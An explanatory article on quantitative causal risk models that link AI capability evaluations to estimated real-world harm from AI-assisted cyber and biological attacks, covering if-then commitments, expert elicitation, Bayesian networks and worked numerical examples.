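# Quantitative causal risk models linking AI capabilities to real-world harm

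## Why does a capability test not tell us the risk?

A quantitative causal risk model of AI describes how an AI system could contribute to a real-world harm and puts a number on each step. The modeller picks a scenario (say, a criminal group that uses a chatbot to help extort money from a hospital), lists the steps between the chatbot's answer and the hospital's loss, and estimates how likely each step is with and without the AI. The result is measured in deaths or dollars. Since 2024, researchers have built such models mainly for biological attacks and cyberattacks. Much of the work comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the non-profit SaferAI, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Forecasting Research Institute.

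Before releasing a model, AI developers run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do and give results such as the share of questions it answered correctly. Somebody deciding whether to release the model needs to know how many more people would get hurt, and a test score on its own gives no way to calculate that. The groups building causal risk models are trying to provide one.

The gap looks widest in biology. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the biology tests of eight developers. The most common kind was the benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark, and models had already reached the ceiling on most of the public ones. On one of the harder sets, about troubleshooting in virology laboratories, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in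 their own specialities. Ho and Berg regarded a poor score on such tests as good news but found a high score very hard to interpret, because the questions leave out things like laboratory access and practical skill. The pass marks also puzzled them. In one trial of the model Claude Opus 4, its developer Anthropic set the mark for significant additional risk at five times the performance of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which would put the mark at 125%, and Anthropic had not published the range of the scale.

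Anthropic (2026) has since described the same difficulty with its own models. It wrote that they pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to help resolve the question, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

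### If-then commitments

Most developers' safety policies bypass this gap with a rule about capabilities called an if-then commitment, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out in detail. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In the paper's worked example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in forms where a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching, and to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) well enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them. Nobody can run the ideal test of X, which would have novices build real weapons, so developers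 use easier tests and can leave a buffer by adding the safeguards when a model gets close to X.

A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the safeguards. Anthropic published a policy based on such thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR later found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. The approach is attractive because people who disagree about whether dangerous AI is close can still agree on what to do if it comes, and because a capability is much easier to test than a risk.

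Critics raise two objections. The first is that the procedure never measures risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a capability as only a source of risk, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that a capability test therefore cannot settle whether a safeguard is in proportion to the threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", but a capability test cannot show how much reduction is sufficient. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. That may be plenty if ten people a year would make such a request and far too little if a hundred thousand would, and a biology score cannot distinguish the two cases. The wording of the thresholds also leaves the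 required amount undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a threshold set at "material uplift" over existing resources, with no figure for what counts as material.

US aviation regulators want failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 aircraft-years. An engineer can compare a design with that limit. By contrast, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that AI companies mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. The paper points out that this can make thresholds too strict, since the harm may never happen if malicious people lack access or society's defences improve.

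This objection is weaker than it was. OpenAI's framework also provides for judging how likely severe harm is once safeguards are in place, and OpenAI (2026) still calls that framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires regular Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk, and Anthropic (2026) describes these reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. But the policy's thresholds still mostly describe what a model can do, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed them.

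The other objection is that evaluators look at each capability alone. Murray and colleagues argue that a capability can be below the level of concern by itself but exceed it when combined with another. Jackson and colleagues extend the point to attackers' motives and targets' defences, and expect both overestimates and underestimates of risk. A small calculation below, after some definitions, supports both arguments.

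### Scenario, likelihood, consequence

The usual definition of risk in safety engineering goes back to Kaplan and Garrick in 1981. As Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, summarise it, a risk is a triplet: a scenario describing what can happen, the likelihood that it happens, and the consequences if it does. In the models of AI misuse a scenario is one particular combination of actor, target and route to harm. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm of a scenario as a product:

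expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Baseline risk is the value of this product when attackers get no useful help from AI. Uplift is whatever AI adds to the attackers' numbers, speed, ability or effect, so it can increase any of the three terms. Marginal risk is the risk with AI minus the baseline, summed over all the scenarios. A large uplift can add little marginal risk. For example, if AI triples an attacker's chance of success from one in a million to three in a million, the marginal risk is very small unless the harm is vast.

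(An expected value also hides the shape of a risk. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and the certainty of 100 deaths have the same expectation, and few people would regulate them identically. Partly for this reason, perhaps, limits on fatalities in other industries more often consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity than of a single figure.)

The numbers in this example are invented. Each year 1,000 groups want to carry out a certain attack, which does $1 million of damage. A group needs a workable plan and special equipment, and any group with both succeeds. Two hundred groups, or 20%, can write the plan, but only 20 have the equipment. Those 20 are the competent groups, so 19 of them can already write the plan, and the baseline is 19 attacks a year.

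A chatbot then doubles the success rate at planning, from 20% to 40%. The 400 groups with plans still have only 20 sets of equipment between them, so attacks rise only from 19 to 20, even though the chatbot's effect would look alarming on a test of planning.

| What AI helps with | Groups with a plan | Groups with equipment | Attacks per year | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 200 | 20 | 19 | none |
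| Planning | 400 | 20 | 20 | $1 million |
| Getting equipment | 200 | 40 | 23 | $4 million |
| Both | 400 | 40 | 28 | $9 million |

The lower two rows apply if the 20 newly equipped groups are ordinary ones, of which about a fifth can plan unaided and two-fifths with the chatbot. The two kinds of help add $1 million and $4 million separately, but $9 million together. An evaluator who tested them one at a time and summed the results would therefore miss nearly half of the marginal risk.

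Modellers can also miss the bottleneck if they reuse a baseline probability. At baseline, 19 of the 200 groups with a plan had equipment, or 9.5%. A modeller who kept that 9.5% and doubled the first step would predict 38 attacks instead of 20, because doubling one factor doubles the product. The modeller will see the bottleneck only by re-estimating the second step for the larger, less capable set of groups that now gets past the first (20 of 400, or 5%). Anterola and colleagues define the probability of each step as conditional on success at the earlier ones, but they also state that their cyber model leaves out correlation between stages and does not vary these probabilities with the type of attacker, which leaves it open to this sort of error.

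### Reactors and computer networks

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem half a century ago, when they needed to estimate the likelihood of disasters too rare to count. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale attempt to do this for a complex engineered system using fault trees and event trees, which analysts still use. A fault tree starts from the accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forwards at each point where a safety system either works or fails. Once analysts assign a probability to every branch, they can calculate how often the whole sequence should occur.

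Cybersecurity has its own version, called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). An analyst estimates ranges for how often attackers will act against an organisation, how vulnerable it is and how much a loss would cost. The analyst then combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a random value for each input, computing the loss, and repeating this many times to see the spread of outcomes.

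Both methods have problems when applied to AI. Reactor analysts can list most of the ways a plant might fail before they start, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose system whose users are strangers with many different purposes. FAIR was designed to model human attackers, whose abilities change slowly. Some models in that style also treat their variables as independent, which is the mistake in the calculation above.

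### The starting point in 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tried to measure uplift with people instead of quiz questions. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students and gave them written tasks covering five stages in the creation of a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), which is the kind of AI behind chatbots. With GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

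It is unclear whether a difference of 0.88 would matter even if it were real. OpenAI tried using a score of eight out of ten as a threshold for concern, but acknowledged that it was difficult to translate such results into a calibrated risk threshold and called for research on what size of effect should worry people. It also noted that dangerous instructions were already easy to find online, yet bioterrorism remained rare. Laboratory access and expertise were therefore more likely to be the bottleneck, and the trial tested neither.

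As an exercise, Walsh (2024), a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, used capability test scores to estimate risk in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*. The paper proposes a quantitative and a qualitative framework for AI and biological risk. The quantitative framework compares pairs of scenarios that differ only in the use of AI, and gives each scenario its own probability and consequence. To try it out, Walsh used OpenAI's accuracy scores as stand-ins for the chance of success at each of five steps, drew from them 10,000 times, multiplied the steps together and assumed a notional 100,000 deaths from a successful attack. The result was 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

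The 1,200 extra deaths are not a finding, and Walsh did not present them as one. The estimate relies on differences that OpenAI could not distinguish from chance, and it treats an examiner's mark for a written plan as the probability of carrying it out. A gain of about 28% at each of five steps then compounds to the 3.4-fold rise. The calculation also leaves out how many people would try, so the 1,700 figure is per attempt, not per year. Walsh did show that translating test scores into risk requires a model, and that the model's assumptions can matter more than the scores.

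Koessler and colleagues at GovAI asked how a decision-maker would use a risk estimate. They proposed risk thresholds, which are limits on harm itself. One might cap the increase, in percentage points, in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage. They considered these better in principle than capability thresholds, but thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide releases and worried that companies would have an incentive to produce low ones. As a compromise, they suggested setting the risk threshold first, using a risk model to find the capability at which risk would exceed it, and then relying mainly on that capability threshold day to day. This scheme requires a risk model, and in 2024 hardly anyone had built one.

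Several groups have tried since. At GovAI, Luca Righetti modelled biological risk and, with Halstead, cyber risk. According to Murray and colleagues, both models start from a hypothetical test result, such as AI enabling ten percentage points more science undergraduates to complete a dangerous laboratory task, and estimate how much more likely a catastrophe becomes, such as an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. Murray and colleagues, at SaferAI, set out a general six-step method, which their colleagues applied to a range of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) to estimate annual economic damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), from Berkeley, estimates whether a cyber threat crosses a risk threshold. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the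 variables pointing to it. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) modelled attackers' costs to look for the expensive steps in a cyberattack that AI makes cheaper. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted the reactor tradition to AI in general, using broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of precise probabilities. Most recently, in July 2026, Anterola and colleagues converted companies' cyber thresholds into expected annual damage. They tried to do the same for biology but concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number.

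## How is a scenario turned into a chain of probabilities?

The six-step method of Murray and colleagues is probably the most detailed one published for building such a model. The modeller chooses scenarios, splits each one into risk factors and estimates every factor for a world without AI. The modeller then picks key risk indicators (measurable results, such as benchmark scores), estimates how the factors change as the scores rise, and combines everything into a figure for annual harm. When the method was published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues had tried it in depth only on cyberattacks. They expect it to suit biological weapons too, but make no claim for diffuse harms such as job losses, which build up through cascading effects over time.

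### From 560 combinations to four factors

A scenario combines an actor, a target and a route. For actors, SaferAI uses a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable state agencies). For targets, it starts from official American and British lists of critical sectors. Crossing these with types of attack gave 560 combinations. The modellers cut these to nine scenarios by dropping implausible combinations, near-duplicates and those where they expected AI to make little difference, and by favouring attacks that have been common in the past. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the target, so comparing them might show whether AI lets the same attackers move up to bigger victims. Murray and colleagues accept the bias towards familiar attacks because they look only twelve months ahead, and wholly new kinds of attack are probably a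 small part of the risk over that period.

Each scenario then gets four factors:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

This is the product from the previous section, with attempts split into two factors. AI could bring in new attackers or let existing groups attack more often, and these are different problems for a defender.

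Most of the modelling goes into the third factor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", or intermediate aims. A tactic becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would end the attack. Each step either succeeds or fails. Preparation often gets a probability of 100%, because a group that fails to prepare never launches an attempt, so the model accounts for that failure in the number of attempts. The model must then represent good preparation as a higher probability of success at later steps.

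How finely to divide a scenario into steps is a judgement call. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match to benchmarks, which also test narrow tasks. But an expert asked only whether a state agency will get into a network can draw on everything they know about such agencies, including routes that nobody has listed. Once the modeller lists the routes, any route left out has a probability of zero in the model. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same narrow step, in which case the product of their estimates describes an attack that none of them had in mind. SaferAI therefore keeps the steps broad for the most capable attackers, whose methods vary widely and often remain unknown.

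### Tying the factors to a benchmark

The first set of numbers describes the baseline. SaferAI gave this a concrete meaning: any AI that the attackers have could not solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. Most of the figures come from published data on the preceding two or three years. (A baseline of zero causes trouble. If amateurs have never attacked a certain kind of plant, there is no number of past attackers to scale up, and the modeller has to choose absolute figures with no history behind them.)

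Next, the modellers need a measure of AI capability. SaferAI reviewed 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. SaferAI rejected most of the others because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI for marking. Each factor depends on whichever of the two benchmarks looks more relevant. Sometimes neither looks very relevant. For example, neither tests skill at deceiving people, so experts have to infer it from results on technical tasks.

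The modellers rank the tasks by difficulty and keep about five, spread from easy to hard. An AI's level is the hardest task it can solve more than nine times in ten, and the modellers assume it can solve all the easier ones. For each level, experts estimate each risk factor, assuming attackers have unrestricted access to an AI of exactly that level (the next section explains how). The modellers then interpolate between these estimates to get a curve relating benchmark score to each factor.

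Anyone with a new model's benchmark scores should be able to read an estimate off the curve without gathering the experts again. This works until models can solve every benchmark task, after which the curve gives the same estimate for all of them.

Asking experts for a new estimate at every level also prevents, in principle, the mistake of reusing a baseline probability, as in the equipment example above. But to save the experts' time, SaferAI does not ask again about steps whose baseline probability is 85% or more. Such a step may be easy only because the people who reach it are skilled. If AI helps less skilled people reach it, the true probability could fall, and the model would not reflect the drop.

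### The chance of getting through every step

Write s₁ for success at the first step, s₂ for success at the second, and so on, and read the vertical bar as "given". The chance of getting through three steps is

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁ and s₂)

This rule of probability holds however the steps depend on one another. SaferAI's experts estimate each term in a shorter form, P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B), the chance of success at a step given success at the step before and the benchmark result B. The argument for dropping the earlier steps is that an attack fails if any step fails, so only unbroken runs of success matter.

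This shortcut works if an attacker can pass a step only after passing all the earlier ones. But SaferAI allows the steps in the formula to follow a different order from the attack itself, in which case success at step two does not guarantee success at step one. The shortcut then also requires that step one make no difference to step three once step two has succeeded. Even if that isn't true, an expert who pictures an attacker who has succeeded at every earlier step will probably give the right probability.

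A better AI helps with several steps at once, which makes success at one step correlate with success at another. Fixing B in every term removes this source of correlation. Other sources remain, such as the attacker's own skill, and a later section discusses how much they matter.

When a step contains several techniques, SaferAI combines them using one of three rules. For example, one technique might work 50% of the time and another 40%.

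- **AND**: the attacker needs both. The chances multiply, giving 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.
- **OR**: either is enough, and the attacker can try both. For independent techniques the chance is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), which gives 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 70%.
- **CHOICE**: either is enough, but the attacker can try only one. The result is an average, weighted by how often attackers pick each technique. If they split evenly, it is 45%.

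So the same two estimates can give 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on a decision the modeller makes before any expert supplies a number. Where a scenario has several complete paths to success, Murray and colleagues also combine them by the OR rule. An OR rule in a Bayesian network normally includes a "leak", a small allowance for routes the modeller did not think of. They set the leak to zero for simplicity, which can only lower the estimate.

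All of this goes into a Bayesian network, where arrows run from the benchmark results to the risk factors and from the risk factors to the total. The modeller enters fixed benchmark results, or a distribution over them if the AI's ability is uncertain, and a program calculates the risk factors and then the total. This network holds defences constant, whereas the Berkeley network represents them as variables.

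*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls this network "somewhat underparameterized", meaning that it has too few probabilities to describe everything that could happen. Three steps have eight possible patterns of success and failure, so a full description needs seven separate probabilities, but the chain has only three. With all 14 tactics, it would have 14 of the 16,383 needed. These are still enough to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, because that depends on only one pattern, the one in which every step succeeds.

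The network has no information about how attackers who fail at one step would have done at later ones. If a defender stops a group at the first step, the probability for the second step does not apply to that group, because it describes only attackers who got past the first, and they are probably better than the group that failed. For the same reason, nobody can use the network to work out what happens if an insider lets in people who could not have got in by themselves. More generally, a user cannot pick any two tactics and get the chance of success at one given success at the other.

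### Carrying the uncertainty through

For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. A program then fits a curve to these estimates.

For probabilities, the curve is a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α / (α + β). For example, if an expert's best guess for a step is 30%, and they are 80% confident that the right figure lies between 17% and 51%, a beta distribution with α = 4 and β = 8 fits those estimates almost exactly. It peaks at 30% and has a mean of 33%.

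Numbers of attackers and sums of money have no natural upper limit. For these SaferAI uses a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with its peak at m and a mean of

(a + 4m + b) / 6

The expert's best guess is m. The program adjusts a and b until the curve matches the expert's range and confidence, so a and b usually lie somewhat outside the range the expert gave. If a is $100,000, m is $250,000 and b is $1.3 million, the mean is $400,000. The curve gives no probability to losses above b, but damage per attack probably has a long tail of rare and enormous losses. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such tails separately.

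The program then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. For each draw, it picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and samples every factor from that expert's curves. The pooled draws form a mixture distribution. Each draw uses a single expert because one person's estimates tend to be related. Someone who thinks AI will help attackers a lot, for example, is likely to give high figures throughout.

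All the spread in the result comes from uncertainty about the inputs, because each draw computes an expected harm rather than simulating which attacks succeed. So if 90% of the draws exceed $1 billion, that means 90% confidence that the average year costs more than $1 billion, but it doesn't mean that nine years in ten will. Murray and colleagues word one of their examples as confidence about the average, but their abstract offers claims about the probability of a given amount of annual damage. To support those claims, they would need a second layer of simulation, which they list as a possible extension.

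The distinction hardly matters when there are hundreds of similar attacks a year, but it is very important for rare catastrophes, where almost no actual year resembles the average.

### A three-step example

In an invented scenario, criminal groups extort money from small clinics. They must get into a clinic's network, reach the patient records and stop the clinic from using them. At baseline, 50 groups make 20 attempts each per year, or 1,000 in all. The three steps succeed 20%, 50% and 90% of the time, so an attempt has a 9% chance of success (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9). The 90 successful attacks cost $200,000 each, or $18 million a year.

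An expert, A, now considers an AI that can solve a certain benchmark task but nothing harder. The second column of the table shows A's best guesses. The third step keeps its baseline value because that value is above 85%.

| Factor | Baseline | A's best guess with AI | Fitted curve | Mean of curve | One draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 60 | PERT, 40 to 110 | 65 | 72 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | PERT, 10 to 70 | 30 | 18 |
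| Step 1 | 20% | 30% | beta, 4 and 8 | 33% | 25% |
| Step 2 | 50% | 60% | beta, 7 and 5 | 58% | 70% |
| Step 3 | 90% | 90% | beta, 10 and 2 | 83% | 85% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | PERT, $100,000 to $1.3 million | $400,000 | $320,000 |
| **Harm per year** | **$18 million** | **$61 million** | | **$126 million** | **$62 million** |

Multiplying the best guesses gives 1,500 attempts, a 16.2% chance of success and 243 successful attacks, which cause $61 million in total harm. The marginal risk is $43 million. Harm has risen 3.4-fold, the product of 1.5 times as many attempts, 1.8 times the chance of success and 1.25 times the damage per successful attack.

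The program needs the curves to run the simulation. In the draw shown, 72 groups make 18 attempts each, for a total of 1,296. Each attempt has a 14.9% chance of success (0.25 × 0.70 × 0.85), which gives about 193 successful attacks. At $320,000 each, they cost $62 million. The next draw might give $30 million and the one after it $250 million.

Over many draws A's figures average $126 million, about twice what the best guesses gave. A hasn't changed any opinion. The curves for attempts and damage stretch much further upwards than downwards, so their means are well above their peaks, and the excess multiplies. This is why SaferAI doesn't simply multiply best guesses. (To find the marginal risk on this footing, the modeller would have to give the baseline factors curves as well. Subtracting $18 million from $126 million would compare a best guess with a mean.)

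A second expert, B, thinks this AI would help only slightly with the first step. B's curves are narrow and give a mean of $20 million. Half of the draws use A's curves and half use B's, so the mixture has a mean of $73 million, with a tall peak near $20 million and a long tail to the right. If the program instead picked an expert separately for each factor, the mean would drop to about $56 million, because A's high figures would seldom occur together. Only one draw in 32 would take all five disputed factors from A.

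A accounts for $63 million of the final $73 million figure. Even in a larger panel, one or two experts with very high estimates can account for most of the mean.

### Bands instead of probabilities, and costs instead of risks

Some researchers doubt that anyone can give sensible point estimates for events without precedent. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad bands instead. An assessor places each scenario in one of six severity bands, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths (with equivalents for money and other harms), and in one of nine likelihood bands, most of them a factor of ten wide. A simplified version of the paper's formula multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows. A table then converts the pair of bands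 into a risk level from 0 to 9. If assessors still disagree after discussion, the highest estimate stands. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer a rough survey of many hazards to a precise study of a few, and bands seem a sensible choice for that. They are poorly suited to judging a safeguard, because each level is so wide. By the table's definitions, level 5 includes scenarios with less than one expected death and scenarios with several thousand, so a measure that cut the risk by nine-tenths might not change the level. The summary also gives only the highest level among the scenarios, so it would be the same for ten scenarios at level 5 as for one.

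In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measure the cost of attacks. They argue that the main danger is AI sharply lowering the cost of stages that used to need months of expert work. They had ten security specialists at Google estimate the working days and money needed for each phase of 13 major attacks if they were repeated without AI. Any phase that used at least 10% of the total counted as a bottleneck. Preparing the attackers' tools was a bottleneck in nine of the cases and took 36% of the resources on average; researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. The researchers then plan to test how far an AI reduces the time, skill and effort that these phases demand, and to sum up the savings in a "cost differential score". This approach is appealing because AI help with a phase that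 takes 3% of the budget can never save an attacker more than 3%. However, the published test of Gemini 2.0 Flash mainly reports how many security challenges the model solved (11 out of 50), which is not yet an estimate of the money saved. Even a good estimate of the saving would not show how many more attacks people would launch at the lower cost. Murray and colleagues chose probabilities partly because cost mixes time, money and knowledge, which are hard to put on one scale, though they concede that a model built only on cost may offer a simpler notion of uplift. SaferAI took its first list of attack types from Rodriguez and colleagues, and its modellers regard the two approaches as complementary.

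## Where do the numbers come from, and how good are they?

Most of the numbers that describe AI's effect in these models are expert judgments, because nobody has data linking a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of success. Modellers collect these judgments through structured procedures known as expert elicitation.

Controlled uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it, would be better evidence. But they are expensive, and some are impossible, since no state spying agency will lend its operators to a trial. They can also test only AI systems that already exist, while a risk model should cover the next system too. Even the baseline figures are shaky. As *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explains, attackers publish very little and mostly describe their successes, victims keep quiet to protect their reputations,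 and sources give widely different values for the same statistic. SaferAI therefore had an expert review each baseline model and usually accepted the changes that the expert suggested. (This has its own problem, because a reviewer who sees a finished model may stay close to its numbers.)

Expert elicitation has a respectable precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. But Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on, and think AI risk modelling relies heavily on elicitation partly to make up for evaluations that don't measure the risk models' inputs.

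### The IDEA protocol

In the Delphi method, the best-known procedure of this kind, experts answer in several rounds and revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymised estimates and reasons. SaferAI uses a modified version called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the material and gives an estimate alone. The experts then discuss their answers and each give a second estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

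The experts hold a discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and question their reasoning, but they don't have to agree. Earlier research found that discussion made answers more accurate, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025).

The four-part question from the previous section (lowest value, highest value, best guess and confidence in the range) also comes from IDEA. People tend to make their ranges too narrow when asked for a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%, so the question lets experts choose their own bounds and then say how confident they are in them. This is supposed to reduce overconfidence, but it can't eliminate it. If an expert claims 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, the program will fit a curve that is too narrow, and nothing later in the calculation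 will correct it.

### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI first tried the protocol on a single step of a single scenario, in which a cybercrime group attacks a large American company in the S&P 500. The experts estimated the chance that the group succeeds in developing and deploying malware, given success at the earlier steps. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI.

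The experts read descriptions of five tasks from Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles described earlier. Cybench's recorded times for the fastest human team to solve each one ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if this were the hardest task its AI could solve. They had 15 minutes per task: seven and a half to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The organisers split the experts into two panels to keep the discussions manageable, and put people from the same organisation on different panels.

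These are the averages of the revised estimates, calculated from the individual answers that the researchers published:

| Fastest human solution of the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (given to the experts) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
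| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded from these answers that the AI systems of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a system able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

Few people produced these figures. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and nine took part. Two of them left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two more who had misunderstood the question. The last three rows therefore come from five people, three in group A and two in group B.

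The two groups disagreed about how much an AI that can solve hard puzzles would help criminals. Group A reasoned that it would help a great deal, because many criminal groups have limited technical skill. Group B thought that the puzzles were too tidy, since real malware development means handling many connected problems at once, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of an AI. On the hardest task, Group A's average is nearly three times the baseline, while Group B's is only one and a half times.

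Some of this gap may have come from the discussions themselves. One member of group B wrote beside the last task that, after talking to the others, they felt they should think more about whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. In other cases the discussion worked as intended, as when another member of group B revised their answer for the easiest task from 75% to 30%. Five people are too few to tell how much of the gap reflects who was in each group and how much reflects what they heard there.

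The format had other weaknesses. The tasks came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task. Several asked how strong the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task reliably or had done so only once. SaferAI's later method resolves the last question by requiring the AI to succeed more than 90% of the time.

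The groups disagreed about what solving a puzzle implies, so more puzzles would not have resolved their disagreement. Murray and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call for tests closer to the real task, such as uplift studies.

### Nine experts, 50 estimates each

For its main study, SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts about a whole scenario in which attackers in the middle of the RAND scale use ransomware to lock up a small business's data and demand payment. It approached 43 experts, and nine accepted.

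In each round, every expert estimated the scenario's ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each of these 50 estimates consisted of four numbers, so each expert gave 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons. The experts did this in their own time, met for an online workshop, and then did it again. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, ran the workshop and questioned the experts' reasoning. One risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, which may help explain why nine took part rather than 43.

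SaferAI checked whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the group, because it had no correct answers to compare their estimates with. For each expert, it calculated the rank correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. A score near 1 means the expert gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the average, and a score near 0 means the two were unrelated. The nine scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so at least one expert was about as confident when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing with it.

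This is a weak test of quality, though. An expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to give a confident estimate that is far from the group's, and would get a low score for it. Nine experts who were all badly wrong could score very well if they agreed with each other.

Two sets of answers looked more obviously odd. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline they had been shown, apparently because they hadn't considered it. Another expert gave the same estimate at all five levels of ability. They may have been inattentive, or they may have believed that the benchmark has no bearing on that factor.

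The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If a step succeeds half the time at baseline, AI can at most double its probability, whereas the number of attackers can go up tenfold.

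That explanation doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the result. Harm is the product of the factors, so a tenfold disagreement about the number of attackers produces a tenfold disagreement about harm. The panel may also have known least about this factor. Security specialists know a lot about how break-ins succeed, but criminologists and economists are arguably better placed to estimate how many more people would take up crime if it became easier.

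### Simulated experts

SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for nine scenarios, but its human panel covered only one, the ransomware attack on small businesses. For the other eight, it simulated experts by giving the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five written personas, each a cybersecurity specialist with a particular background and temperament, and having the model estimate every factor as each persona. SaferAI prompted the model to work out what a benchmark task requires, propose an estimate, check it for over- and underconfidence, and consider what it would imply in practice. A second round of estimates made no significant difference, so SaferAI used only one round. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

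On the scenario that both panels estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large. Because of such differences, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one in some settings. The close match on probabilities therefore provides only limited reassurance about the risk estimates, since the quantities strongly affect the total.

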